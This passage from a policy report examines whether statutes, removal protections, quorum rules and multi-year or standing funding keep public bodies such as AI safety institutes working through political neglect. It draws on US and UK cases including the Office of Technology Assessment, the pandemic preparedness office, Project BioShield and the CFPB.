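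Lewis's model contains no measure of how strongly an agency's founders or users supported it, so it cannot rule this out. The model could also underestimate how much a statute protects an agency. If Moe is right that founders seek legal protection when they expect their opponents to take power, statutory agencies may face more danger than most. Some of the effect is probably real, because a statute removes the easiest way to close an agency, but it is hard to say how much.

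The same doubt applies to the other kinds of insulation that Lewis linked to longer survival, including in his 2003 book, *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design*. A coalition strong enough to win fixed terms for an agency's leaders is likely to help the agency in other ways too.

Lewis's estimate may not apply to CAISI, because he recorded how each agency began, whereas Obernolte's bill would give a statute to a centre that the Commerce Department has already created. Still, the bill's passage would be some evidence that the centre had allies in Congress, and having allies might help it as much as the text of the law.

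British evidence on this point is thinner. Greasley and Hanretty did not test legal basis separately, but they found that non-ministerial departments and executive public bodies had only 54% of the yearly risk of termination that advisory bodies had. Non-ministerial departments are established by legislation and run by a board or director-general instead of a minister. Executive public bodies have their own legal personality but do not always need an act of Parliament. Both types usually have more staff and money than advisory bodies, so size could explain as much of the difference as legal basis.

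Risk also varied with a body's purpose, and regulators had half the risk of bodies that represented consumers or other groups. Greasley and Hanretty argue that abolishing a regulator harms a government because investors then have less reason to trust its promises about the rules. This could protect a future British AI regulator if companies had invested in reliance on its rules, but it would give less protection to an institute that only advises ministers. Bodies that supply expertise also had a lower estimated risk than representative bodies, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Classifying bodies by purpose required judgment, and the two researchers initially agreed in 76% of cases.

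### When another party takes over

Lewis found that an American agency's yearly risk of being closed was about 67% higher when the president belonged to a different party from the president in office when the agency was created. The risk was also about twice as high when one party held both the White House and Congress, because the agency's defenders then had no branch from which to block a closure.

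Agencies faced the greatest risk of termination when they were founded under one party's complete control and the other party later gained complete control. Lewis estimated that this raised the risk by 236%, though his published coefficients imply an even larger increase. These agencies were about 20% less likely to survive ten years and 25% less likely to survive thirty.

The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on scientific and technical questions. Many Republicans resented its expansion into subjects such as health care, according to *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004). Their resentment hardly mattered while Democrats controlled Congress, but Republicans won both houses in 1994 and the office closed the next year.

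Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, found a similar pattern for federal programmes, which can end while the agencies that run them carry on. They tracked domestic programmes that Congress had established from 1971 onwards, and closures and restructurings were common. Congress was most likely to cut, change or end a programme when its party make-up had changed substantially since it created the programme. A new majority could therefore end an AI testing programme and leave the surrounding agency alone.

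Greasley and Hanretty found that in Britain, the ideological distance between a government and the one that had founded a body had practically no effect on the body's risk of being closed. They measured this distance by using budget speeches to place each government on a left-right scale. They had expected the effect to be stronger in Britain, because a government with a majority in the Commons faces few obstacles. Right-wing governments closed more bodies overall, but did not single out the ones their opponents had created.

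They suggest three explanations. British governments may not build their own preferences into public bodies as thoroughly as American ones do. Each party may avoid closing the other's bodies because it expects the other to retaliate. Or the bodies may adjust to each new government just enough that it sees no need to close them. If the third explanation is right, some of the bodies that survived in the British data did so by drifting from their missions.

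A change of minister may matter more in Britain than a change of party. In *The Politics of Agency Death*, Oliver James and colleagues studied British executive agencies, which deliver services under a minister's direction, between 1989 and 2012. Missing performance targets did not make an agency more likely to close. The results are consistent with ministers wanting to make their mark by ending agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that attract a lot of media coverage. A loss of public attention might therefore help a British AI body slightly, because a new minister would gain less publicity from reorganising it.

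### Age, money and war

Anthony Downs, who described the issue-attention cycle, also wrote in 1967 that the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die. In his account, an agency is most at risk just after it is created and becomes safer as its ties with the groups it serves grow stronger. Theories of insulation suggest instead that the risk grows with age, because an agency's founding coalition is strongest at the start and then breaks up.

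Carpenter and Lewis found that an American agency's risk of being abolished rose at first, peaked about five years after its creation and then fell, which fits neither account.

Carpenter and Lewis explain the early rise by how politicians learn. Politicians who create an agency do not know whether it will do the job well or follow their wishes, and news about it is rare and mostly bad. Closing an agency is expensive and hard to undo, so they wait for more evidence. After a few years, some agencies have failed badly enough to justify closing them, while those that remain have given politicians more reason to trust them. Carpenter and Lewis acknowledge that the curve would look much the same if an agency's founding coalition decayed at first and the agency later built a new one.

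Britain and the United States both announced their AI institutes in November 2023, so the five-year mark falls in November 2028, the month of the next American presidential election. Britain must hold a general election by August 2029. An average over hundreds of agencies cannot show when any one of them will be in danger, but it does suggest that an agency is not yet safe after surviving three years.

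Carpenter and Lewis found that American agencies were less likely to end when the deficit was high, even though politicians usually justify closures as a way to save money. Closure costs money in the short run, since the government has to pay departing staff and may have to buy off the agency's supporters. Much of the work also often continues elsewhere, which limits the savings. In 1996 the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, told Congress that an official estimate had put the savings from an earlier plan to abolish her department at only $3.5 million, the cost of her own office and staff.

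In Britain, Greasley and Hanretty found that high public debt generally raised the risk of termination, especially under left-wing governments. The risk rose for bodies in roughly their third to seventh years, but seemed to fall for the youngest and oldest ones. This complicated pattern may not hold elsewhere. Neither result is very reassuring for a body short of money, because a government that cannot afford to close it can still cut its budget, and these data do not record a cut as a termination.

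War endangered American agencies more than a hostile president did. Lewis estimated that agencies ended at about two and a half times the peacetime rate during the wars in Korea, Vietnam and the Persian Gulf, when presidents rearranged the government to support the fighting. Much of this was reorganisation, so the agencies' work may have continued.

### Bodies missing from the counts

These studies left out organisations like the AI testing institutes. Lewis excluded research institutions, purely advisory bodies and offices too small for the government manual, and CAISI is a small testing and research office inside a larger agency. Greasley and Hanretty studied bodies at arm's length from ministers, whereas AISI is part of a ministry. Small offices are probably easier to close than the agencies in the data, although Lewis found no clear effect of having a separate budget line, his main measure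 of size. The findings therefore apply better to a future AI regulator with its own statute and budget than to either institute in its current form.

The data are also old. Lewis's series ends in 1997 and Greasley and Hanretty's in 2008, so neither covers the American reorganisations of 2025.

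## Can a law keep a body working when those in power do not want it?

Statutes have generally done little to keep bodies working when the people who control their money and appointments do not want them to. The main exceptions are laws that give ministers or other officials outside the body a duty with a deadline, and that someone can enforce in court. The law that set up the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, is still in force, although the office closed in 1995.

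### A law without money

Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because lawmakers depended on the executive branch for much of their advice on new technology. To keep either party from controlling the office, Congress had a board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, set its policies and appoint its director for up to six years. OTA produced about 750 assessments and other papers, and its budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a briefing for Congress.

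These safeguards depended on Congress as a whole wanting OTA to continue. The Republicans who took control in 1995 wanted a smaller government and looked for savings in Congress's own budget. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible, called OTA's service invaluable but argued that other agencies did the same work. Some members proposed moving a smaller version into the Congressional Research Service, with $15 million instead of $22 million and 50 fewer jobs. The Senate Appropriations Committee objected that the merger would harm the research service. Congress provided $3.6 million for an orderly closure, and the office shut on 29 September 1995, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The OTA Legacy*.

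Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) without repealing the 1972 law that created it. OTA still has a legal right to information from every executive agency, but it has no employees to request it. The law also never required committees to wait for an assessment before voting, and critics complained that some reports took 18 months or more and arrived after the decision. If Congress had required an assessment before it approved a large weapons programme, for example, closing the office would have caused an immediate problem.

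Because the law survives, Congress could in principle revive the body just by adding money to an annual spending bill, but it has repeatedly declined to do so. In 2016 the House rejected a proposal for $2.5 million by 223 votes to 179. In 2019 the House approved $6 million, but the final spending law provided nothing.

Meanwhile, technology assessment partly recovered at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO began with a pilot project of up to $500,000 in the 2002 budget. By 2019 it had published 16 technology assessments and was opening a dedicated science and technology office, which it planned to expand from 49 staff to as many as 140. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress never gave GAO specific statutory authority for this work and relied instead on instructions in the reports that accompany spending bills. Funding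 an established agency therefore did more to revive the work than keeping a dedicated but unfunded statute.

### A law without staff

Congress created the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR) in December 2022, after COVID-19 exposed poor coordination between departments. Unlike the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which lost its funding, OPPR lost its staff.

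The White House pandemic preparedness office peaked at 15 employees in 2024, according to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*. One of its former leaders, writing in the online magazine Think Global Health, counts more than 20. The office was coordinating the response to bird flu until the day President Trump returned to office in January 2025, Goodman reported for CNN in *As bird flu continues to spread, Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness*. The new administration inherited six staff members, all of whom had left by the end of June.

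The office stayed empty for about a year. In early July 2026, after outbreaks of measles, hantavirus on a cruise ship and Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the White House brought in Sara Brenner, a former Food and Drug Administration (FDA) official, to lead it. She was its only reported employee. A former White House official told NOTUS that nobody could run the office "as an army of one". The White House replied that three of its policy councils were handling pandemic preparedness together. On 30 November the health secretary announced that Brenner would become acting head of the FDA, according to ABC News' *What to know about acting FDA Commissioner Dr. Sara Brenner* (2026). The office will be empty again unless she holds both posts or someone replaces her.

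The statute assigns almost all of its duties to the director, so a president can stop the work by leaving that one post vacant. The director must advise the president, lead a working group of several departments and report to Congress on biological threats every two years. The U.S. Code's *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy* section lets the director appoint "not more than 25" employees but sets no minimum. Under the section's timetable, a report to Congress was due at the end of June 2026, days before Brenner's appointment, when the office had no staff of its own to write it.

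OPPR can be compared with the National Security Council's directorate for biosecurity and pandemic response, which was also in the White House but had no such statute behind it. The directorate's head, Gerald Parker, resigned in July 2025, leaving it empty too. (Some news reports described Parker as the head of OPPR, but that office's former leader says Parker never held the post.) The two offices emptied within weeks of each other, and when the White House appointed Brenner a year later, it also sent one biosecurity specialist back to the council. One comparison proves little, but it is hard to see any practical protection that the statute gave OPPR.

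The former leader argues that the administration failed in its legal obligation to maintain the office. That reading of the law is reasonable, but the obligation is difficult to enforce. American courts generally hear a case only from someone who has suffered a specific injury, and the risk of a badly managed pandemic falls on everyone. In July, the campaign group American Oversight (2026) took the narrower route of requesting the office's records. The Freedom of Information Act lets people sue when an agency refuses such a request, although it exempts some White House offices. The group might learn what the office failed to do, but it could not use the Act to make the office carry out those duties.

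### A board without a law

The Cyber Safety Review Board had no statute of its own. President Joe Biden ordered its creation in May 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up the following February to investigate serious hacking incidents, much as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes. Its members were senior officials and security experts from private companies. In April 2024 the board reported on how hackers linked to China used weaknesses at Microsoft to read the email of senior American officials. It blamed a series of avoidable errors and called the company's security culture inadequate.

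On 20 January 2025, the first day of Trump's second term, the acting homeland security secretary dismissed everyone from the department's advisory committees, including this board. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies. The dismissals did not revoke Biden's order, so the board also continued to exist legally.

In 2023 the Biden administration had asked Congress to put the board into law and let it demand documents, but Congress had not done so. A statute might not have helped much, since the pandemic office had one and still lost all its staff within six months. To keep the investigation going, Congress would also have had to protect the board's members from dismissal.

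### Dismissals and empty seats

Congress has often tried to protect officials by allowing the president to dismiss them only for good cause. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld such a *removal protection* for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. In March 2025 Trump dismissed both of the FTC's Democratic members. Their dismissal letters contained no accusation of misconduct, and the only reason given was that their service was "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities", according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026).

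One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, challenged her dismissal and lost. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the FTC's removal protection was unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it on his behalf. The FTC exercises that power when it issues binding rules, judges cases against companies or takes them to court.

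The ruling formally covers only the FTC, but dozens of commissions have similar protections against removal. The president can now probably fire their members at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Federal Reserve is the main exception. On the same day, the Court upheld removal protection for its governors because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes that decision as narrow because it rested on the administration's failure to let the governor argue her case before dismissing her.

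The Court also left open whether a president can directly dismiss officials whom agency heads appoint. Law professor Gillian Metzger told the ABA Journal that the majority's language was broad enough to give Trump control over virtually all federal employees. Finding out whether lower courts read it that way may take years of litigation.

The surviving part of *Humphrey's Executor* is the observation that an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power" may fall outside the rule. An American AI safety commission that only tested models and published the results might therefore still be able to have protected members, but one that could fine a developer or block a release almost certainly could not. So Congress might put testing in a protected commission and enforcement in an ordinary department. Even then, the commission's protection would be uncertain, because the Court declined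 to define the limits of executive power.

Fixed terms and limits on how many members may come from one party also protect a commission less after *Slaughter*, because a president can dismiss the other party's members and leave their seats empty. After the dismissals of March 2025, the FTC had two commissioners, both Republicans.

A commission cannot act if empty seats leave it without a *quorum*, the minimum number of members it needs to make a valid decision. The National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between employers and unions, has five seats and needs three members to act. Trump's dismissal of Gwynne Wilcox in January 2025 left it with two, and the board could not decide cases for most of that year. The FTC could carry on with two members because its rules base the quorum only on the commissioners in office.

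A president can stop a body from making decisions without dismissing anyone, by leaving seats empty. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal, lacked the quorum it needed to vote from January 2017 to March 2022, because members' terms ended and nobody replaced them. By the time it could vote again, about 3,800 cases were waiting.

The Congressional Research Service lists quorum rules among the tools that Congress still has. If a commission needs a minimum number of members to act, the Senate can limit a president's use of it by refusing to confirm nominees. Congress could also require more than a simple majority for important decisions, so that at least one member of the minority party had to agree. These rules suit a body whose founders fear that a president will misuse it, but they are a poor choice for a safety body whose founders fear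 neglect, because a president who wants it to do nothing can leave its seats empty. A safety body would be better protected from neglect if its law let career staff continue to test models and publish results without a vote.

### Britain's cull of public bodies

Moe and Caldwell claim that legal structure protects agencies less in a parliamentary system. Britain provided a test in 2010, when its new coalition government reviewed 901 public bodies and announced in October that it would abolish 192 of them, partly to save money and partly to return decisions to ministers.

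The Sustainable Development Commission had advised the government on environmental policy and monitored its record since 2000, but no Act of Parliament required it to exist. In July 2010 the environment department announced that it would withdraw its funding, and the commission closed the following March.

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which licenses fertility clinics and embryo research under an Act of 1990, survived a plan by ministers to divide its work among other regulators. Several peers objected to the plan during House of Lords debates on the bill that became the Public Bodies Act 2011, which let ministers close or reorganise listed bodies by order, with Parliament's approval, without a new Act for each. Most respondents to a 2012 government consultation also opposed the plan, and the government dropped it in January 2013.

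The authority's statute may have saved it, but the two bodies also did very different work. Clinics may not create embryos for patients without a licence, so someone had to keep issuing licences, and ministers had to persuade doctors and patients that another regulator would do it equally well. Nobody needed the Sustainable Development Commission's permission for anything. The authority's survival is therefore evidence for both the reliance view and the insulation view.

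The Audit Commission, which oversaw the auditing of English councils, shows better what a statute adds on its own. Ministers announced its abolition in August 2010, but they needed a new Act to carry it out, which Parliament did not pass until 2014. The statute kept the commission open until March 2015, more than four years after the announcement, although it handed its remaining in-house audits to private firms in 2012. A delay that long could keep an AI safety body open past the next general election, but its staff might leave sooner once ministers had announced its closure.

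### The duty to answer

The Climate Change Act 2008 deals with neglect differently, by putting the heaviest duties on ministers. They must set a legal limit, known as a carbon budget, on Britain's greenhouse gas emissions for every five-year period, about 12 years in advance. The Act also created the Climate Change Committee, a small group of experts with a permanent staff, which recommends the level of each budget. A government that chooses a different level must publish its reasons. The committee reports to Parliament on progress every June, and the government must respond by 15 October.

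This timetable revives attention on a schedule, somewhat as Hamilton hoped, without putting the committee's existence to a vote. Ministers must say each year which advice they reject, whether or not the public is interested in climate change. The committee had no permanent chair for about two years after Lord Deben left in June 2023, and it kept publishing its reports under an interim chair. By contrast, the pandemic office's work stopped when its posts emptied. But the committee kept its staff and budget, which probably mattered as much as the wording of the Act.

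The duties on ministers also gave outsiders something to enforce. Friends of the Earth, ClientEarth and the Good Law Project took the government to the High Court over its plan for reaching net zero emissions. In July 2022 the court found that the minister had approved it without enough information about how its policies would meet the carbon budget, and ordered the government to produce a new report by the following March. In May 2024 the court found the replacement unlawful too. English courts will review a minister's decision for anyone with a sufficient interest in it, so campaigners did not need a special clause to sue. Still, the judges could only make ministers plan properly, and did not order them to adopt any particular policy.

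A law that constrains ministers this much also gives them a reason to repeal it. The House of Commons passed the Climate Change Bill in 2008 by 463 votes to 3. But in October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised that her party would repeal the Act if it won the next election, and Reform UK also wants to abandon the net zero target. The former Conservative prime minister Theresa May criticised the pledge, as did the Confederation of British Industry, which said the Act had helped to attract investment. If a party committed to repeal wins a majority, the committee's future may depend on how hard businesses fight for it.

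### Which clauses did the work

The clause that only establishes a body gave the least protection. It stops an administration from abolishing the body through an internal reorganisation, which would help CAISI somewhat, but it did not keep OTA or the pandemic office working.

Mandatory duties worked better when they fell on an official whose post governments always fill. The Climate Change Act binds the secretary of state, while the pandemic law mostly binds a director whom the president does not have to appoint. An AI safety law could make a cabinet minister responsible for ensuring that tests take place, and for publishing the results if the testing body has no head.

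Deadlines are useful because a missed date is easy to prove, but someone has to enforce them. In 2025 Trump ordered new guidelines for research that could make pathogens more dangerous, with deadlines of 90, 120 and 180 days. NOTUS reported that the guidelines had still not appeared more than a year later, and a former official blamed staff turnover in the responsible White House offices. Officials who can miss deadlines set by their own president are unlikely to worry about one in a law he dislikes unless someone can take them to court.

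A duty to respond takes little work to meet and seems to help keep a body's work visible, though a minister can satisfy it with a few evasive pages. The other duties were effective mostly because someone could sue to enforce them. A right to sue is harder to provide in the United States, but Congress did so in the Clean Air Act of 1970, which lets citizens sue the Environmental Protection Agency when it fails to carry out a mandatory duty, provided they can show that the failure harms them. Employees can sometimes show such harm when outsiders cannot, and in March 2025 a judge temporarily blocked mass dismissals at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, partly because the law requires the bureau to perform certain tasks. A right to sue would not have saved OTA, because a court cannot order Congress to appropriate money.

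Even a weak statute makes a body harder to close, at least where ministers want formal abolition, as the Audit Commission's long closure shows. The evidence that a statute also makes a body easier to revive is more mixed. The White House restarted the pandemic office, which has a statute, with a single appointment and no new law, but it refilled the National Security Council's biosecurity team, which has none, just as easily. Congress has been able to revive OTA under its existing law for three decades and has not done so.

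A dormant statute is probably more useful to a regulator than to an advisory body. A government that becomes alarmed can hire advisers again if it can find people with the skills. But the power to fine developers or demand their records generally has to come from a legislature, which might take years to agree on a new law. If the old law is still in force, a government can use those powers as soon as it has the money and staff.

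## Does money promised for several years outlast a lull?

Money promised for several years protects a public body fairly well when politicians have only stopped paying attention. It protects the body much less when they want the work to stop, because a new majority can take the money back and a hostile director can decline to spend it.

### Four ways to fund a public body

Most American agencies depend on *annual appropriations*, which cover a fiscal year from 1 October to 30 September. They have to persuade Congress to fund them every year, including years when few people are interested in their work.

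The money also tends to arrive late. When Congress misses its deadline, it usually passes a *continuing resolution*, a stopgap law that funds agencies at roughly the previous year's level. By late November 2026 the House had passed three of the twelve regular spending bills for the year that began on 1 October, and the Senate had passed none, according to the law firm Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). A continuing resolution was due to expire on 11 December, and the White House budget office was preparing for another lasting until 31 March.

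Suppose Congress gave an AI testing office $20 million last year and plans to give it $50 million this year. Under a six-month continuing resolution, the office could spend about $10 million by the end of March, at last year's rate. It would then have six months to spend the other $40 million, and could hardly hire well at that pace. Congress can make exceptions (*anomalies*) for programmes that need more. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that the budget office's latest list includes $2 billion for NASA's Artemis moon programme and more than $20 billion for submarines. A small safety office would need someone powerful to ask on its behalf. If Congress passes nothing, agencies without money must stop most of their work, as they did for 43 days in autumn 2025.

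A *multi-year appropriation* lets an agency spend one sum over several years, and an *advance appropriation* approves money now for use in a later year. Both spare the agency from having to seek funding every year. But they are ordinary laws, so a later Congress can cancel or redirect whatever remains unspent.

In a British spending review, the Treasury agrees each department's budget for several years at once, which is called a *spending settlement*. The review of June 2025 set day-to-day budgets until March 2029 and investment budgets until March 2030. A settlement is a promise between ministers with no legal force, and Parliament still votes the money every year. A new government can reopen it. In May 2010 the incoming coalition announced £6.2 billion of cuts to budgets for a financial year that had started the month before. Inflation can also reduce what a settlement buys, as it did after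 the 2021 review, which fixed budgets in cash a year before inflation passed 11%.

A settlement also goes to the whole department, and its ministers decide how much each unit receives. AISI is one of those units, so a minister who lost interest could shrink it without reopening the settlement. A spending announcement that no settlement covers offers even less protection. In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying its predecessor had promised them without setting the money aside. It revived the Edinburgh supercomputer the following year.

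With *standing funding*, a permanent law gives a body income outside the yearly vote, such as a levy on industry or a share of another public institution's earnings. The money continues through a lull unless legislators change the law to reduce or stop it, though someone inside the government may have to request it first.

### Project BioShield's ten-year fund

After the anthrax letters of 2001, the United States made an unusually long funding promise. The government wanted vaccines and drugs against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks, but few companies were making them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act*, drug makers said such attacks were too rare to create a real commercial market. A new treatment could cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and the government might be the only large customer.

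In October 2003 Congress provided $5.593 billion, available until September 2013. The Project BioShield Act of 2004 reserved this money for buying medical products against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Officials could sign a contract that fixed the price and quantity up to eight years before they expected delivery. The contract could also pay the company up to half the total as the company reached agreed stages of development.

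A contract to buy a product once it is ready is worth little if the buyer may have no money by then. If a company had needed to win eight annual votes, each with a 90% chance of success, its chance of winning all eight would have been about 43% (0.9⁸). A fund that already existed removed most of that risk. Officials could commit no more than $3.4 billion in the first five years, according to *Project BioShield Funding*, an archived health department page. This limit kept about $2.2 billion for the second half of the decade.

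The department spent more slowly than Congress had expected. It awarded its first contract, worth $879 million, to VaxGen for an anthrax vaccine, then cancelled it in 2006 after VaxGen missed a deadline. Over the ten years the department committed $3.3 billion to buying medical products, an average of $330 million a year instead of the planned $560 million. Large unspent sums built up, and in 2009 Congress began using them for other things.

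By 2013 Congress had removed $2.291 billion, or 41% of the fund. It cancelled only $25 million of this and moved the rest to other programmes. About $1.8 billion went to the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), an office that it created in 2006 to help companies develop products that were not yet ready for a purchase contract. Another $304 million paid for basic research on biodefence and infectious diseases, and $137 million for preparations against pandemic flu.

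So the promise did not bind later Congresses to the fund's original purpose, but nearly all the money stayed in closely related work. Some of the redirection was probably sensible, because the fund could buy products only once they were fairly close to completion, and BARDA paid for the stage before that. Congress also approved the flu money in March 2009, only weeks before swine flu appeared. We can't tell from the record whether legislators would have cut the money altogether if drug companies and health officials had not wanted it for something else.

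When the ten years ended, Congress went back to annual funding. It provided $255 million for purchases in 2014, less than half of the $560 million a year it had authorized and less than the department had committed in an average year. Developers told the Congressional Research Service that a multi-year fund made it easier to attract investors and to justify a project inside their own companies. The service replied that the Defense Department and NASA managed long, complicated purchases with annual money. It also warned that a longer advance fund would give later Congresses more chances to divert its money.

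The end of the fund did little harm to the work as a whole. In 2014 Congress also gave BARDA $415 million directly for the first time, so development and purchasing together received $670 million in new money, more than the old fund had provided in an average year. After the Ebola epidemic of 2014, annual funding for purchases rose, reaching $735 million by 2019. Companies lobbied for this programme, and an epidemic reminded people why it existed. A programme without either might have fared worse. The Congressional Research Service noted that legislators could take years without an attack as a sign that the spending was no longer justified.

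An AI testing institute spends most of its money on salaries and computing, so it needs a ten-year purchase guarantee less. But an engineer who leaves a well-paid job at a frontier developer takes a similar risk that legislators will later vote against funding the work. A fund sized to what the institute could spend each year would reassure recruits without leaving a large unspent balance that others could take.

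### Cancelling money that Congress has already voted

A *rescission* is a law that cancels money before an agency has committed it. *Impoundment* is a president's refusal to spend money that Congress has provided, or a delay in spending it. President Nixon impounded so much that Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act in 1974 to limit the practice.

Under the Act, a president who wants to cancel spending must ask Congress, and may freeze the money for 45 days of congressional session while it decides. The Senate cannot filibuster a bill that grants the request. If Congress does not pass one, the president must release the money. If the president refuses, the comptroller general, who heads the congressional auditor GAO, can sue.

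In July 2025 Congress used this procedure to cancel roughly $9 billion, including $1.1 billion for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting. Congress had funded the corporation two years in advance since the 1970s to protect it from political pressure. The cancellation eliminated both years of funding, and the next month the corporation announced that it would close. Republicans had long tried to defund it, and the advance funding did not protect it once they controlled the White House and both houses of Congress.

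A *pocket rescission* avoids the vote. The president sends the request so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before the 45 days are over. As the Cato Institute's *Congress Should Put an End to Pocket Rescissions* (2026) explains, the programme then loses its money if Congress does nothing, whereas under the normal timetable inaction would save it. GAO considers the tactic illegal.

Trump used a pocket rescission in 2025, the first in nearly 50 years, to cancel $4.9 billion of foreign aid. The Supreme Court let the money lapse. It ruled at an early stage that the groups suing probably had no right to sue, and never decided whether the tactic was lawful, according to *Trump Unilaterally Cancels Congressionally Approved Spending on Immigration Services* in The UnPopulist, a newsletter critical of the president. On 25 September 2026, five days before the fiscal year ended, Trump did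 the same with $810 million, this time mostly for domestic programmes. The House was out of session until after the November elections. GAO objected again, Boston 25 News reported in *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*.

If private groups cannot sue, enforcement may depend on the comptroller general. Trump has nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy to his budget director, for the 15-year post. A Senate committee approved him 8 to 7, and its senior Democrat complained that Ueland had "parroted the president's opposition" to the Impoundment Control Act, according to FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, and Akin expects their leading budget negotiators to insist on limits to pocket rescissions. One House Democrat has proposed requiring the budget office to release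 money at least 90 days before it expires.

Congress could reduce the risk without waiting for that reform by making an AI body's budget available until it is spent, as it did for Project BioShield in 2014. A pocket rescission works only on money that is about to expire. A president could still withhold the budget unlawfully, but the money would not expire on 30 September.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

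The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has some of the best-protected funding of any American regulator. Congress created it in 2010, after the financial crisis, to supervise mortgages, credit cards and other consumer finance. Its founders expected banks to attack it through the yearly budget, so they let it draw money from the Federal Reserve, which earns most of its income from interest on bonds. Every quarter the Federal Reserve must pay the bureau the amount its director considers reasonably necessary, up to an annual cap.

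A trade group for payday lenders argued that this was unconstitutional, because the Constitution allows the government to spend money only under appropriations made by law. In May 2024 the Supreme Court rejected that argument by 7 votes to 2. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation need only be a law that identifies a source of public money and the purposes it may serve, so Congress does not have to vote on it every year. Congress could therefore fund an AI regulator in a similar way.

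But Congress can also lower the cap on the CFPB's funding. The cap was originally 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. In July 2025 Republicans lowered it to 6.5% in a budget law that needed only a simple majority in the Senate. The Senate Banking Committee had first proposed a cap of zero, but Senate rules for such bills did not allow it. The new cap was $445 million, down from $785.4 million in 2024, according to American Banker's *Vought capitulates to court order, asks for CFPB funding*.

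The bureau's own leader did more damage than the cap. Russell Vought, Trump's budget director, became its acting head in February 2025 and requested no money for the spring quarter. In November the Justice Department gave him a legal argument for continuing to request none. The bureau draws on the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", which the department's lawyers took to mean profits. The Federal Reserve was paying out more in interest than it earned, so on this reading the bureau had nothing to draw on.

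Judge Amy Berman Jackson rejected that argument on 30 December 2025 and ruled that the phrase meant everything the Federal Reserve earns before expenses. Faced with possible contempt of court, Vought requested $145 million the next month. Two more federal judges have since agreed with Jackson. One of them, Ann Aiken in Oregon, ruled in September 2026 in a case brought by twenty-two states and the District of Columbia. She held that the law requires the director to request the money the bureau needs, and that Vought's refusal also violated the constitutional separation of powers, according to Mondaq's *Third District Court Rejects OLC’s Interpretation Of CFPB Funding Statute*.

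Vought's requests then fell to $75.8 million for the spring quarter and $51.7 million for the summer. In his summer letter to the Federal Reserve, he said he was requesting this sum only to comply with a court order and that the CFPB could do its legal duties with "a significantly smaller budget" (CFPB, 2026). The bureau drew about $273 million for the fiscal year, roughly 60% of what the lower cap allowed.

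Meanwhile the administration tried to dismiss most of the CFPB's staff. Judge Jackson blocked the first attempt with an order in March 2025, so a year later the administration produced a new plan that would leave 556 employees. In June 2026 an appeals court kept her order in force (Berry, 2026, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*) and sent the new plan back to her for review. The two sides then agreed to pause the case until the Senate confirmed a permanent director. The Senate Banking Committee advanced the nominee, Brian Johnson, on a party-line vote in September. If nobody holds the post by 3 January 2027, both sides must tell the court the next day whether the pause should continue (National Law Review, 2026, *Court Pauses Litigation Over CFPB Workforce Reduction Plan*).

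Many employees retired or left voluntarily before the outcome was known. The bureau's workforce shrank from 1,748 in January 2025 to 1,069 in July 2026, according to figures in Popular Information's *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers*, a newsletter article. The bureau closed 83% of its ongoing examinations of companies. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* found in December 2026 that the bureau had opened one enforcement case under its new priorities, compared with between 8 and 56 a year previously. The bureau says it wanted to reduce the burden on companies and stay within its legal authority.

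The CFPB was hollowed out even though it could still afford to do its job. Its finance chief told the court in July that it could pay its current staff indefinitely, even under the lower cap, as long as its spending rose no faster than labour costs.

Standing funding protected the bureau better before 2025. House Republicans tried for years to move the bureau into the annual budget, but they failed and it kept operating. Even in early 2018, when another acting director, Mick Mulvaney, requested no money for one quarter, the bureau ran on its reserves and later resumed its requests. A hostile majority could have cut its funding much more easily if it had depended on annual money. The law firm Ballard Spahr's *The CFPB Has Retreated* (2026) suggests that the bureau could regain its former standing in January 2029, when the next president takes office. A new director would still have a legal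 source of money, but would have less of it and far fewer experienced staff.

The founders left one weak point by making the money depend on a request from the director. An AI safety law could instead require a fixed transfer every quarter unless Congress voted otherwise. A hostile director might leave that money unspent, but a successor could then use it to rebuild.

### The price of protection

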